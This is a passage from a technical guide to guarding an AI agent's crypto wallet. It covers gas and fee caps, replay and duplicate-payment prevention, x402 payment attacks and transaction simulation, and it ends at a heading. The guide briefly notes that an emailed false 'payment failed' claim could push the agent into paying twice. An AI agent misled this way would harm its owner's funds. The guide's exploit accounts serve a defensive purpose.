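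An agent that trades all day needs a looser cap on losses than the $5,000 budget. In Ghosh's 200 harmless transactions, the budget caused nine refusals because fees and ordinary price changes had gradually used it up. These refusals occurred in three of the five sessions, after 23 to 31 transactions. He suggests making the budget proportional to trading volume, or measuring losses against the expected cost of each trade. A fixed budget is simpler and works well for an agent that makes one swap a month.

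Before enforcing the caps, the owner can test them on last year's payments. Five suppliers who invoice monthly give 60 payments to test. If the guard would have refused several payments to one supplier, the owner should raise only that supplier's cap. The owner should personally sign a single unusual bill, such as an annual charge of $9,000, because a per-transaction cap high enough to allow it would apply to every other payment for the rest of the year.

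## Gas limits and fee caps

Each transaction's maximum fee counts toward the value caps, but those caps are far too high to control fees. Under the example's $5,000 cap per transaction, the agent could pay an 800 USDC invoice and a $4,200 fee. The guard therefore needs separate, much lower fee limits.

### How Ethereum calculates a fee

Ethereum has used its present fee rule since August 2021. As Buterin, Conner and colleagues (2019), in *EIP-1559*, describe it, the protocol sets a base fee per unit of gas for each block and destroys what senders pay of it. The sender can add a tip, which goes to the validator. The total is

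fee = gas used × (base fee + tip) ≤ gas limit × maximum fee per gas

The tip is the maximum priority fee, or whatever the maximum fee leaves after the base fee if that is less.

Suppose the agent proposes a swap with a gas limit of 200,000 and a maximum fee of 50 gwei per unit. The fee can't exceed 10 million gwei, which is 0.01 ETH or $25. If a software error makes the maximum fee a thousand times too high, at 50,000 gwei, the swap could cost up to 10 ETH, or $25,000.

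The actual cost depends on the tip. With a base fee of 9.5 gwei and a tip of 1 gwei, the swap costs at most $5.25, however high the maximum fee is. The sender loses close to $25,000 only if the tip is also near 50,000 gwei. The guard should limit both the maximum fee and the tip. An excessive tip is also a payment to a validator who isn't on the allowlist. Transactions in Ethereum's older format have a single gas price, which the sender pays in full, so the guard should refuse that format.

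The network rejects a transaction if the account can't cover the ETH being sent plus the gas limit times the maximum fee. The example wallet holds 4 ETH, so the network would reject the request for 10 ETH. But if the maximum fee were 400 times too high instead of 1,000, the request would be for exactly 4 ETH, and the network would accept it.

### Setting the limits

The guard can set a gas limit by requesting an estimate from a node. The node runs the transaction on the current state and returns the gas it would need, about 65,000 for a typical token transfer. The state may change before the real transaction runs, so the guard adds a margin. A 50% margin raises the limit to 97,500, which was rounded up to 100,000 for the 4,000 USDC payment. Ethereum refunds unused gas, so the margin costs nothing if the transaction succeeds.

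The maximum fee needs a margin because the base fee may rise while the transaction waits. The base fee can rise by at most one eighth per block, so five full blocks in a row, which take about a minute, would multiply it by about 1.8 (1.125⁵). A maximum fee of twice the base fee covers that rise. Cyfrin uses the same factor in an example with a base fee of 100 gwei and a maximum of 200. For the 4,000 USDC payment, doubling a base fee of 9.5 gwei and adding a tip of 1 gwei gives a maximum fee of 20 gwei. The payment would then cost about $1.71 of the permitted $5.

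The guard also needs fixed ceilings, because an estimate simply goes up when a contract wastes gas or the network is busy. The example company could use these:

| | Transfer or approval | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Gas limit | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Maximum fee per gas | 50 gwei | 50 gwei |
| Maximum priority fee per gas | 2 gwei | 2 gwei |
| Highest possible fee | $12.50 | $25 |

The gap between the usual 20 gwei and the ceiling of 50 leaves room for the higher fee needed to replace a stuck transaction. If the base fee goes above 50 gwei, the agent can't pay anyone until it drops back. Suppliers can usually wait a day, but an agent that has to top up a loan before the lender sells the collateral would need a higher ceiling.

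### DeversiFi's $23.7 million fee

On 27 September 2021, someone used a hardware wallet to deposit 100,000 USDT with DeversiFi, a trading service. The fee was 7,676 ETH, worth $23.7 million according to The Block's *Bitfinex just spent $23.7 million in fees* (2021).

DeversiFi, now rhino.fi, attributed the fee in its post-mortem to a software library that mishandled decimals. DeversiFi's website calculated the priority fee from recent blocks, and the result sometimes included a fraction of a wei. The library, which built the transaction, supported only whole numbers, but it corrupted decimals instead of rejecting them. In one test it turned 33974230439.550003 wei, about 34 gwei, into 35624562649959629 wei, roughly a million times as much.

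Other users had already encountered the same error, but hardly any of them had enough ETH to cover the fee, so their transactions failed. When they tried again, the transaction usually worked because the new fee happened to be a whole number. DeversiFi had seen occasional failures without knowing the cause. The hardware wallet should have given the user a chance to notice the fee, but Ledger devices sometimes displayed very large fees in hexadecimal and didn't display the priority fee.

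The miner who had received the fee returned 7,626 ETH the same day, and DeversiFi let them keep the other 50.

Checking the gas limit times the maximum fee per gas against a ceiling just before signing would have caught DeversiFi's fee error, even with a ceiling of $10,000. The check has to read the finished transaction, because the intended fee of about 34 gwei was reasonable and the error arose only when the library encoded it. DeversiFi later added a fee ceiling and decided to investigate every failed transaction as a possible defect.

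### The protocol's own gas ceiling

Ethereum also limits the gas in a single transaction. *EIP-7825* (Rebuffo and Wahrstätter, 2024) proposed a ceiling of 16,777,216 (2²⁴) gas, which took effect with the Fusaka upgrade in December 2025. *Execution Engine*, from Base, gives the same ceiling for Base.

The ceiling stops one transaction from overloading the nodes. It does little to protect a wallet's owner, because it is 84 times the example's limit for a swap and doesn't restrict the price per unit of gas. At 20 gwei per unit, a transaction could still cost $839. *Capping Transaction Gas*, a study of 252 million transactions, found that the ceiling would affect only a small number of sophisticated users.

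Glamsterdam, Ethereum's next upgrade, will change these numbers. *EIP-8037* (Silva, Perez and colleagues, 2025) increases the gas required to add permanent records to the blockchain. A new storage slot, such as a new entry in a token's table of balances, will take 97,920 gas instead of 20,000. The first payment to a supplier who has never held USDC creates such an entry, so it would run out of gas under the example's limit of 100,000.

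The gas required for plain ETH transfers will change too. A transfer now uses 21,000 gas, but Dwellir, a company that runs blockchain nodes, gives a figure of 204,600 for a transfer to a never-used address after the change. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) warns that software with stored gas constants will set its limits too low and cause failures. A higher gas limit could fix most of the problems the foundation found when it replayed past transactions under the new gas schedule.

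The protocol's ceiling will also loosen after the upgrade, because it will apply only to computation, not to the gas charged for new records. The Ethereum Foundation's *Announcing the Platåberget Testnet* (2026) describes a target of about 200 million gas, apparently per block. A transaction with a limit that high and a maximum fee of 20 gwei would authorise a fee of 4 ETH, the example wallet's whole balance. The guard's own ceilings will therefore matter more. The owner should keep them in the policy, where they are easy to change, and try new values on a test network before the upgrade.

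### Why a gas limit doesn't protect the money

Gas measures computation, and the USDC contract does the same computation whatever the amount. Gas use differs only because of the call data, where a non-zero byte adds 16 gas and a zero byte adds 4. An amount of 10 USDC has three non-zero bytes and 10 million USDC has five, so the larger transfer uses 24 more gas. At 20 gwei, that costs about a tenth of a cent. The 4,000 USDC payment also has three non-zero bytes, so it uses the same amount of gas as sending 10 USDC.

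Suppose the agent gets stuck in a loop and sends $50 in USDC 1,000 times. Each transfer uses 65,000 gas, within its limit of 100,000. At 1 gwei per unit of gas, the fee for each transfer is about 16 cents, so the loop sends $50,000 in USDC and spends $162.50 on fees. A guard that checks only each transaction's gas and fees would not flag any of the transfers.

A total fee budget doesn't help much either. A $50 budget would stop the loop only after 307 transfers, when $15,350 had already left the wallet. The rolling value caps have to stop this kind of loss.

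### Failed transactions and the fee budget

An agent can also get stuck in a loop that spends only fees. Failed transactions still cost gas, and one that runs out of gas is charged for its whole limit. If an agent keeps retrying a transfer that needs 65,000 gas with a limit of 60,000, it pays for 60,000 gas each time and the supplier never gets the money.

*Quantifying the Value of Revert Protection* (2024) states that reverted trades on Uniswap-style exchanges typically use 10–20% of the gas of a successful transaction. *Time Is Money* (2026) reports about 26% for two Uniswap v2 pools, based on swaps run on a local copy of Ethereum.

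Suppose a successful swap uses 150,000 gas and a failed one uses 26% of that, or 39,000. At 10.5 gwei, each failure costs about $1.02. An agent that retried in every block would make 7,200 attempts a day and use up the wallet's 4 ETH in about 33 hours, without moving any USDC. The company then couldn't pay its suppliers, or even cancel an approval, until someone sent the wallet more ETH.

Other people can also cause the failures. Polymarket, a prediction market, matches bets on its own servers and pays the gas to submit them to the Polygon blockchain. *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,037,304 of these submissions that reverted in the year to August 2026. It attributes just under half of them to attacks in which a user who was about to lose a bet made the submission fail, for example by moving the money out of their wallet first. These attacks cost Polymarket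 about $162,000 in gas. In the worst hour, 24.3% of submissions failed. The attackers used large numbers of disposable wallets, so blocking individual accounts had limited effect.

The remedy is a fee budget for all the wallet's transactions, including failed ones. In a normal month, the example agent makes five payments, one approval and one swap, with maximum fees totaling $40. Adding 25% gives a budget of $50 over a rolling 30 days. As with the value caps, the guard first reserves each transaction's maximum fee, then replaces it with the actual fee. The earlier cap on trading losses and swap fees wouldn't be enough by itself, because it doesn't cover fees for failed payments to suppliers.

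The guard should also count failures, because when gas is cheap, a transaction can fail many times before a dollar budget runs out. At 1 gwei, a failed swap costs about 10 cents, and $50 would pay for more than 500 of them. A reasonable rule for this company is to stop signing after three failures in a row, or five in a day, until a person finds the cause. The count should include transactions that nodes reject without charging a fee, since the DeversiFi error first showed up as such a rejection. An agent that trades in fast markets would need a higher threshold, because some of its swaps will fail whenever prices move.

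LambdaClass' *Ethereum Agent* describes a code library with separate built-in limits on gas spending and value, and a minimum balance that the agent can't spend. This reserve would leave the owner some ETH to cancel approvals in an emergency.

### Layer-2 networks and sponsored fees

A layer-2 network charges the sender for computation and for posting data to Ethereum. Base and OP Mainnet deduct the data charge separately, so the gas limit times the maximum fee doesn't cover it. The guard has to get an estimate of the data charge and add it to that product before comparing the total with the fee cap.

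*First-Spammed, First-Served* (Gogol, Schneider and Tessone, 2025) puts these fees below one cent after Ethereum's March 2024 upgrade. At one cent each, a $50 budget would allow 5,000 transactions, so the number of failures matters more than the budget. The paper also found that more than 10% of transactions on these networks reverted, compared with about 1% on Ethereum, mostly because trading bots submitted many copies of the same swap. An agent that pays suppliers should therefore fail less often.

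Monad charges for the gas limit rather than the gas used, according to a commenter in the forum discussion of *EIP-8037*. Adding a 50% margin to the limit would therefore raise the fee on Monad by 50%.

Someone else can also pay the fee. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes how an agent with an ERC-4337 smart-contract wallet can pay in tokens instead of ETH, or sign a request that a relayer submits and pays for. If the agent pays in USDC, the 4 ETH in the wallet no longer limits the fee. The service that collects the USDC may need approval to spend it, so the guard should put that service on the allowlist, cap the approval and count its charges toward the fee budget. The guard also has to add up the separate gas limits that an ERC-4337 request sets for checking the request and for running the call.

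If a sponsor pays the whole fee, a loop of failed transactions costs the company nothing, so the sponsor is the one that needs a fee budget. The company's guard should still count failures, because the sponsor may stop paying for an agent that wastes its money, which would also stop the company's payments to suppliers.

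## Preventing replayed signatures and duplicate payments

An agent that retries a payment that already went through pays the supplier twice, while retrying a failed transaction wastes only a fee. Ethereum has rules against reusing a signature but none against paying an invoice twice, so the guard has to treat these as separate problems.

A replay reuses an old signature, while in a duplicate payment the agent signs a new transaction for a debt it has already paid. The standards for transactions and signed messages prevent most replays, as long as the guard checks that each signature covers the right fields. A node cannot distinguish a duplicate payment from any other payment, so the guard needs its own records to catch duplicates.

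### Fields that prevent reuse

The account nonce prevents anyone from running a transaction twice on one chain, so nodes reject a second copy of the 4,000 USDC payment with nonce 17. An account must also use its nonces in order. *ERC-3009* (Kim, Britz and Knott, 2020) explains that a transaction whose nonce is too high waits until the account has used the lower ones. A payment the agent signs today with nonce 25 might execute weeks later, when nobody expects it. The guard should therefore assign the nonces itself.

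The nonce doesn't prevent replay on a second chain, where the same account has a separate count. This became a practical problem in July 2016, when the fork over The DAO produced two chains, Ethereum and Ethereum Classic, with the same accounts, balances and nonces. A payment signed for one chain was also valid on the other. If someone who had owned 100 ETH before the fork sent it to an exchange afterwards, anyone could copy the signed transaction to Ethereum Classic, and the owner's 100 ETC would go to the exchange's address too. A customer who withdrew ETH from an exchange could also replay the withdrawal and collect the exchange's ETC. Careful owners avoided replays by first sending their coins through a contract that forwarded them to a different address on each chain.

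That October, *EIP-155* (Buterin, 2016) proposed adding a chain ID to the data that the key signs. Until then, a signature covered only the nonce, gas price, gas limit, recipient, value and call data. Ethereum adopted the change at block 2,675,000 but kept accepting transactions signed without a chain ID. Chainstack's *EVM only replay protected EIP-155 transactions error* reports that most modern node software refuses these transactions over public connections. That refusal is a node setting, and a validator could still include such a transaction if it arrived another way. The example guard already refuses Ethereum's older transaction format, and the newer formats always contain a chain ID, so the guard only has to check that the ID is 1.

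Signed messages, unlike transactions, don't use the account nonce. The example agent can't sign any, but an owner who wants an agent to buy data from web services will probably have to allow some. *EIP 712* (Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans) defines the usual format. Before signing, the wallet combines the message with a domain separator, a number computed from details such as the application's name, the chain ID and the address of the contract that will check the signature. An order signed for one exchange is therefore invalid at another, even if both use the same message format.

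Each of those details is optional, so the guard should refuse a message that lacks the chain ID or the contract address, and compare both with the allowlist. A developer can also make the chain ID ineffective. Zellic's *EIP-712 replayable signature in case of fork* describes a lending project whose contract stored its domain separator permanently. The project had removed the standard check that recalculates the separator if the chain ID changes, so signatures would have worked on both chains after a fork. Zellic rated the flaw's severity high and its likelihood low, and the project fixed it.

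EIP 712 warns that it "does not include replay protection". A message tied to the right contract and chain can still reach that contract twice, so the contract has to make sure the second copy has no effect.

USDC prevents replay of signed transfers by following ERC-3009. Each message contains the payer, the payee, the amount, a 32-byte nonce, and the times before and after which it is invalid. The contract records every nonce an account has used and rejects a repeat. Anyone can call `authorizationState` to check whether a nonce has been used. Kim and colleagues chose random nonces instead of sequential ones so that a wallet could have many messages outstanding without one blocking another. The drawback is that an agent can sign two messages for one bill, and both will be valid at once.

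| Field | Reuse it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Account nonce | Same transaction again on one chain | Use on another chain |
| Chain ID | Same transaction on another chain | A new transaction for the same debt |
| Domain separator | A message used with another contract or chain | The same contract receives the message twice |
| Nonce in a signed transfer | A second use of that message | A new message for the same debt |
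| Expiry time | Use after the deadline | Unwanted use before the deadline |

### Signatures that stay valid too long or in too many places

Suppose an agent signs a message authorizing a 500 USDC transfer to a data provider whose server then crashes, and the company buys the data elsewhere. If the message has no deadline, whoever holds it can still collect the 500 USDC a year later. The sample code in ERC-3009 sets a deadline of one hour. A purchase that takes seconds could have a deadline of five minutes, and the guard should refuse anything much longer. ERC-3009 also describes a way to cancel an unused message, but token contracts don't have to support it, and the holder may submit the message before the cancellation takes effect.

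*EIP-7702* (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) specifies the Pectra transaction type that lets an ordinary account run contract code. The owner signs a delegation containing a chain ID, the address of the code and the account's nonce. If the chain ID is zero, the delegation is valid on every chain that supports this transaction type. This is convenient for owners who want the same wallet code everywhere, but the address may hold different code on another chain, and that code would have unrestricted access to the account.

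The nonce limits this exposure because it must match the account's count on each chain. But a new key has a count of zero on every chain, so if its owner's first act is to sign a delegation with chain ID zero, a stranger can submit it on all of them. The delegation also remains in place if the rest of the transaction fails. The example guard blocks all delegations, and an owner who wants one should sign it personally for a single chain.

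After a delegation, the new code must also reject used signatures, because the network doesn't. Otherwise, someone could submit the same signed order for 4,000 USDC twelve times and move 48,000 of the wallet's 50,000 USDC.

Solana transactions normally expire, which prevents a signed transaction from being used late. Each one includes the hash, or digital fingerprint, of a recent block, and validators reject the transaction once that block is too old, after roughly 90 seconds according to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*. Solana also offers durable nonces for people who need more time, for example to collect several signatures. A durable nonce is a value stored on the blockchain that replaces the recent hash. The nonce changes when the transaction runs, so the transaction can't run twice, but until then the transaction doesn't expire.

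Thieves used durable nonces against Drift, a trading platform on Solana, on 1 April 2026. Drift described the theft as "a novel attack involving durable nonces" (Garcia, 2026, *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million from Solana*). BlockSec (2026) estimates the loss at about $285.3 million. Any two members of a five-person council could exercise Drift's administrative powers. Halborn's *Explained* reports that the attackers tricked council members into signing transactions with hidden approvals. Two signatures gave the attackers control of the platform, and because the signatures didn't expire, the attackers could wait until they were ready to use them.

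The attackers at Drift used the signatures late rather than twice, so the theft wasn't a replay. But a guard's check today can't establish that a transaction will still be harmless in a month. An automated signer seldom needs more than 90 seconds, so the owner of an agent on Solana can have the guard refuse durable nonces. A company that needs signatures from directors in different time zones can't avoid them as easily.

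### How one invoice becomes three payments

Suppose the guard approves the 4,000 USDC payment and the wallet software broadcasts it with nonce 17. A node accepts the transaction and passes it on, but the connection drops before the node's reply arrives. The agent gets a timeout error and tries again. Its payment tool builds a new transaction and requests the next nonce from the node, which counts the pending payment and returns 18. The reply to the second broadcast is lost too, so the agent tries a third time, with nonce 19.

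| Nonce | Result the agent saw | What happened | USDC left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Timeout | Supplier received 4,000 | 46,000 |
| 18 | Timeout | Supplier received 4,000 | 42,000 |
| 19 | Success | Supplier received 4,000 | 38,000 |

The company has now paid 12,000 USDC for a 4,000 USDC invoice. All three transactions are valid, go to a listed supplier and stay within the $5,000 per-transaction cap. The example's monthly cap for this supplier would stop the second payment, but only because one normal invoice uses up most of it. If the supplier instead sent eight invoices of 500 USDC a month, the agent could pay one of them twice and the total of 4,500 USDC would still be within the monthly cap.

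After a timeout, the agent can't tell from the error message whether the node never received the transaction, is holding it as pending, or has already received a block containing it. If the agent always retries with a new transaction, it will sometimes pay twice, but if it never retries, the supplier will sometimes go unpaid. The agent can safely broadcast the original signed bytes again in all three cases, because only one transaction with nonce 17 can enter the chain.

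### Paying each invoice once

The guard can prevent duplicates by giving each debt a payment ID and tying that ID to one nonce:

1. Derive the payment ID from the supplier's record in the accounting system and the invoice number. Add an instalment number if the company pays the invoice in parts.
2. Look for the ID in a database that survives restarts. If it is there, continue with the recorded payment. Otherwise, save the ID with a nonce, recipient and amount, in one step that no other request can interrupt.
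3. Sign the transaction, and save the signed bytes before sending them anywhere.
4. Broadcast the transaction. If no reply arrives, look it up by its hash, which the wallet software can compute from the signed bytes, and broadcast the same bytes again if necessary.
5. If the payment is stuck because its fee is too low, sign a replacement with the same nonce, recipient and amount and a higher fee. Save that version too.
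6. When the payment is final and its receipt reports success, mark the ID as paid permanently.
7. Release the ID for a new attempt only when none of the saved versions can execute any more.

The ID should contain only information that stays the same when the agent retries a payment. A timestamp or random number would give every retry a new ID. Including the amount is also risky, because an agent that first read 4,000 and then 4,000.50 would produce two IDs for one invoice. The guard itself should fetch the supplier and invoice number from the accounting system. Otherwise, an attacker could send an email claiming that the last payment had failed and persuade the agent to resubmit the payment under a new invoice number.

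Some suppliers reuse invoice numbers. If one restarts from 1 every January, the ID has to include the year. For a subscription without invoices, the ID could use the billing month. The method also fails if a supplier reissues an unpaid bill under a new number and the company pays both. Matching payments to orders as well as invoices would catch that mistake.

People are most likely to get the last step wrong, because it's tempting to release an ID after an hour without news. The time that has passed doesn't matter on Ethereum, where a signed transaction doesn't expire. The guard has to check what happened to the nonce:

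| What the guard finds | Can the first attempt still pay? | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No node seems to have the transaction | Yes, if anyone kept a copy | Broadcast the same bytes |
| The payment has been pending for hours | Yes | Replace it with the same nonce |
| It succeeded but isn't final | It has paid, unless a reorganisation removes it | Wait |
| It is final and successful | It has paid | Refuse further attempts |
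| It is final but reverted | No | Release the ID |
| A different transaction with nonce 17 is final | No | Release the ID |

If the company cancels the payment instead, it should keep the ID locked until the cancelling transaction with nonce 17 is final, because the original payment might still be confirmed first.

On Solana, an ordinary transaction expires. The guard can release the ID a few minutes later, once it has confirmed that no finalized block contains the payment.

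For signed USDC transfers, the guard can compute the message's 32-byte nonce as a hash of the payment ID and a secret. The secret prevents outsiders from guessing the company's invoice numbers and checking them against the nonce. Two messages for the same bill will have the same nonce, so the token contract will accept only one, even if the guard loses its database. ERC-3009 describes the nonces as random, but the contract doesn't check how the wallet chose them. Ordinary Ethereum payments can't use this method because account nonces have to follow in sequence.

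### Restarts and parallel agents

The order of the steps matters if the guard's machine loses power. A crash just after step 2 leaves an ID and nonce 17 in the database but no signed bytes, so the guard can sign the payment again with nonce 17 when it restarts. Even if an earlier signed transaction had left the machine, only one of the two could execute because both use nonce 17. After a crash during the broadcast, the guard finds the saved bytes and sends them again. If it had saved its records only after broadcasting, it would have no trace of the payment and would start a new one.

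Restoring the database from last night's backup is more dangerous, because today's payments will be missing. At startup, the guard should compare the account's nonce on the blockchain with its own records. If the account's next nonce is 20 and the records stop at 16, three transactions are missing, and someone has to add them before the guard signs anything else.

Several agents can also find the same invoice in a shared mailbox. If they all have to use one database, the first request saves the payment ID, and a check for that ID blocks the others. The database itself has to refuse a second entry with the same ID, because simultaneous requests could otherwise all pass the check, as they can with value caps.

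Parallel agents also need a shared source of nonces. If two of them ask a node for the next nonce at the same moment, both may get 18 and sign payments to different suppliers. At most one of those payments can go through. The other agent may think its payment is still pending, and its supplier will keep waiting.

The account nonce protects only one account on one chain. Suppose the company keeps a backup wallet on Base and its agent switches to it whenever Ethereum seems slow. The agent could pay the invoice on Base while the first payment was still pending on Ethereum, and both would succeed. The company's wallets therefore have to share one record of payment IDs, so that an ID locked in one wallet is locked in all of them.

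With this protection, a database failure stops every payment. A company with five monthly suppliers can tolerate that for a day. An agent that buys data from web services several times a minute would need a database with a live backup that is always up to date.

### When one x402 payment buys several responses

In an x402 purchase, the server requests payment, and the agent repeats its web request with a signed USDC transfer message attached. The server then has a facilitator verify the message and settle the payment by submitting the message to the blockchain. Verification takes milliseconds and settlement takes seconds, so a server designed for speed may respond after verification but before settlement finishes.

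In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) ran more than 25,000 payment requests on local blockchains and Base's test network. They also examined three software kits for building x402 services and four live test endpoints (web addresses that accept x402 payments). In the local tests, when the server kept no record of used payments, sending one payment 50 times produced 50 responses, but the token contract settled the payment only once.

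Li and colleagues then sent a single payment to a live test endpoint in 1,000 simultaneous requests. In the strongest round, the server gave 248 responses for one settlement. Each response was priced at $0.001, so the seller lost about 25 cents. They didn't report this as a typical rate, and they estimated the number of settlements from changes in the account's balance.

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, ran 50 rounds of 20 simultaneous requests against their own shop, using real money on Base and Coinbase's official facilitator. In three rounds (6%), the shop delivered twice for one payment, and it never delivered more than twice. With so few rounds, the true rate for this setup could plausibly be between 2% and 16%.

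Ling and colleagues also reused a payment for a different item at the same price. This worked in all 100 rounds because the signed message covers the payee and the amount but not the item. The seller still receives the price, but a buyer could use a payment for an ordinary item to get one that was sold out or restricted. Of the 868 hosts they found in Coinbase's registry of x402 services, 38% offered several items at the same price and so might be exposed, though the attack would not necessarily work on all of them.

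Sellers can also lose money if a blockchain reorganisation removes a payment after they respond. In simulations by Li and colleagues, up to 5.18% of responses went unpaid. However, they assumed a 5% chance of a reorganisation, which is hundreds of millions of times higher than the rate Base reports, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary conditions there.

### When the buyer pays and gets nothing

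An agent's owner has more reason to worry about failures in which the buyer loses. Li and colleagues showed one on a live test endpoint by copying the signed message from a request and submitting it to the USDC contract before the facilitator did. The contract moved the payer's money and marked the nonce as used. The server's attempt to settle then failed because the nonce had been used, and the server again replied that payment was required.

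The attacker needs to see the request, for instance by controlling a proxy that decrypts web traffic or a system that logs it. The attack is sabotage more than theft, because the message fixes the recipient and the money still goes to the seller. The buyer is charged but gets no data.

Kim and colleagues had warned about a similar problem in ERC-3009. Their standard includes a second function, `receiveWithAuthorization`, which only the payee can call. This would stop an outsider from submitting the message, but the payee would have to submit every payment and pay the gas. Ling and colleagues note that x402's standard payment scheme instead requires the function that anyone can call.

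The buyer can also lose money without an attacker. If a facilitator stops waiting before the blockchain confirms a payment, it reports failure while the transaction is still pending. The payment may then go through, leaving the seller with money that its records don't show. Ling and colleagues cite a public bug report about this kind of timeout on Base.

A variant of x402 called `upto` has a weaker defence against replay. The buyer signs a spending cap, and the seller deducts the actual cost of each request, such as a request for text from a language model. The deductions have no nonce. In all ten trials, Ling and colleagues reused one authorisation for further calls until the money ran out. With a cap of $1 and a price of one cent per call, someone who had copied the authorisation could make up to 99 calls at the buyer's expense.

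A dishonest buyer can exploit the same scheme. Ling and colleagues sent 50 simultaneous requests to an AI service with a cap of about one cent. The service answered all 50, but only four payments settled, and it collected about 2% of what it had earned. The scheme is still rare, and their survey found 39 listed resources.

### Proposed fixes

| Problem | Who loses | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| One payment buys several responses | Seller | Record the payment and item before responding (Li and colleagues), or lock the nonce during settlement (Ling and colleagues) |
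| A payment for one item buys another | Seller | Include the item (Li and colleagues) or a hash of the whole request (Ling and colleagues) in the signed message |
| An outsider submits the payment first | Buyer | Accept it only from the facilitator named in the message (Li and colleagues) |
| Simultaneous requests exceed a spending cap | Seller | Hold the full cap in a contract and refund the unused part (Ling and colleagues) |

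The server's record of used payments works like the guard's payment IDs, but it prevents one payment from being used for two purchases. Li and colleagues prove that it prevents replay as long as the server keeps the record. They also have the server reject messages dated more than a set time W before or after the current time. A message dated W in the future would pass this check for 2W, so the server should keep each record for longer than that, which means more than ten minutes if W is five.

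Ling and colleagues combined defences against every problem except item swapping, which requires a change to the signed message. None of 500 attacks succeeded, which puts the success rate below 0.6% with 95% confidence. The defences added 28 milliseconds to a request that took about a second. Their nonce lock needs the same caution as a payment ID. The buyer's message may still be valid after a timeout, so the facilitator should keep the lock until the payment is final or the message has expired.

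None of these fixes forces a seller to deliver. Li and colleagues assume that servers follow the protocol and leave fully malicious ones for future work.

The buyer's guard can at least avoid paying again. If a server asks for payment after the agent has already sent one, the guard should call `authorizationState` to check whether the contract has used that payment's nonce. If it has, the agent has paid and should ask the seller for the data, with the transaction as proof. If the nonce is unused and the message hasn't expired, the agent can send the same message again. The guard should sign a new message only when the old one has expired and a final block shows that its nonce is still unused. Without this check, an agent retrying a one-cent data request every second could spend $36 in an hour and receive nothing.

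## Simulating the transaction and binding its outcome

A transaction can pass every check described so far and still have effects that aren't visible in its call data. The guard looks for these effects by simulating the transaction, which means running it on a copy of the current blockchain state.

A simulation predicts a transaction's outcome but can't guarantee it, because the blockchain's state may change between the guard's check and execution (state drift). The guard therefore also needs a condition that cancels the transaction if the real result is worse than the policy allows.

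### What a simulation runs

The guard gives the unsigned transaction to a node, or to a copy of the node software on its own machine. The software loads the balances, contract code and stored data from the latest block, runs the call as if the wallet had signed it, and records every inner call and every change. It then discards the changes, so the simulation incurs no fee and uses no nonce.

Some transactions work only if an earlier one has already run. The example agent approves the exchange to withdraw 500 USDC and then swaps the USDC. If the approval isn't in a block yet, a simulation of the swap alone will fail, so the guard has to run both in order on the same copy of the blockchain's state.

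The guard then compares the state before and after. For the 500 USDC swap, it should look for four things:

| What the guard reads | Expected result | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Balance changes | 500 USDC less, about 0.199 ETH more | Too little ETH arrives, or another token leaves |
| Remaining approvals | The exchange can withdraw 0 USDC | Anyone can still withdraw tokens |
| Ownership | No change | The wallet has a new owner or new code |
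| Recipients | Only the exchange's pool receives USDC | An unlisted address receives anything |

Checking only balances isn't enough, because a malicious contract could deliver the promised ETH and keep an approval that lets it withdraw more USDC the next day.

The guard should get the balances from the token contracts and the blockchain, not from events, the log entries that contracts write as they run. *EIP-7906*, a draft change to Ethereum, points out that a contract can log a transfer that never happened or make a transfer without logging it (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025).

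A simulation is also only as accurate as the blockchain state it runs on. *Trust minimized transaction simulation using state proofs* notes that wallets usually trust whatever state their node provider sends them. It proposes checking that state with cryptographic proofs and comparing the answers of several nodes. A small company could do the comparison by using two providers and refusing to sign when their answers differ.

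*Override Simulation Errors*, from the wallet company Fordefi's documentation, explains that a simulation may fail, time out or wrongly predict a failure, and that the policy engine may then be unable to find the right rule. Fordefi lets a user sign anyway. A guard that refuses by default blocks the transaction instead, so an attacker can't get past the simulation by making it time out.

### How the state drifts after the check

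Algithami advises agents to treat Ethereum's public pool of pending transactions as hostile. The best-known danger is the sandwich attack, in which a trader sees a pending swap and buys the same token just before it, pushing the price up. The victim then buys at the higher price, and the trader sells immediately afterwards.

*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) gives a real example from 10 May 2025, involving a token called RATO:

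| Order in the block | Trader | Paid | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Attacker | 1.587 ETH | 319.5 million RATO |
| Second | Victim | 0.830 ETH | 157.4 million RATO |
| Third | Attacker | 319.5 million RATO | 1.642 ETH |

Without the attack, the victim would have received 167.1 million RATO, so they lost 5.8%. A simulation run before the attacker's purchase would have predicted the full 167.1 million. The attacker made about $128. In the dataset this example comes from, sandwich attacks averaged more than 4,400 a day between October 2022 and September 2024.

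Sending the swap privately to the firms that assemble blocks reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) confirmed 2,932 attacks on privately sent transactions in November and December 2024. The victims lost about $409,000, or $131 per transaction on average. *No Place to Hide* (2026) puts the gross profit from attacks on protected transactions on Ethereum at around $10 each. The threat seems smaller on layer-2 networks, where *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) found that most trades that look like sandwiches aren't genuine attacks, and that the median one lost money after costs.

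A contract upgrade can also cause drift. Suppose an agent is about to deposit 20,000 USDC in a lending service whose contract is a proxy, and the simulation shows a normal deposit. If whoever holds the upgrade key replaces the code before the transaction executes, the new code can take the money and give nothing back.

A token's creator can cause a similar loss if the token deducts a percentage fee from every transfer and the creator can raise the rate. If an exchange sends the wallet 1,000 such tokens, 990 arrive when the fee is 1%, but only 100 arrive when it is 90%. Likewise, if the wallet pays a supplier the right amount when the fee is 90%, the supplier receives only a tenth of it.

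Attackers have exploited this gap. *T₀ vs T₁*, a blog post that credits the security firm Scam Sniffer, describes a theft of about $460,000 in January 2025. The victim's wallet displayed a claim for a small amount of ETH. In the 30 seconds the victim spent reviewing it, the attackers changed the contract's state, and the transaction then emptied the wallet. An automated guard decides much faster than a person, but the contract's state can still change while the transaction waits for a block.

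*WalletProbe* (Hu, He and Wang, 2025) tested 39 browser extensions that serve as wallets or check transactions for them. Ten could simulate transactions, and all ten were exposed to changes made earlier in the same block. The paper calls this an inherent limitation of simulators, which can't predict what other people's transactions will do first.

### Contracts that behave differently under simulation

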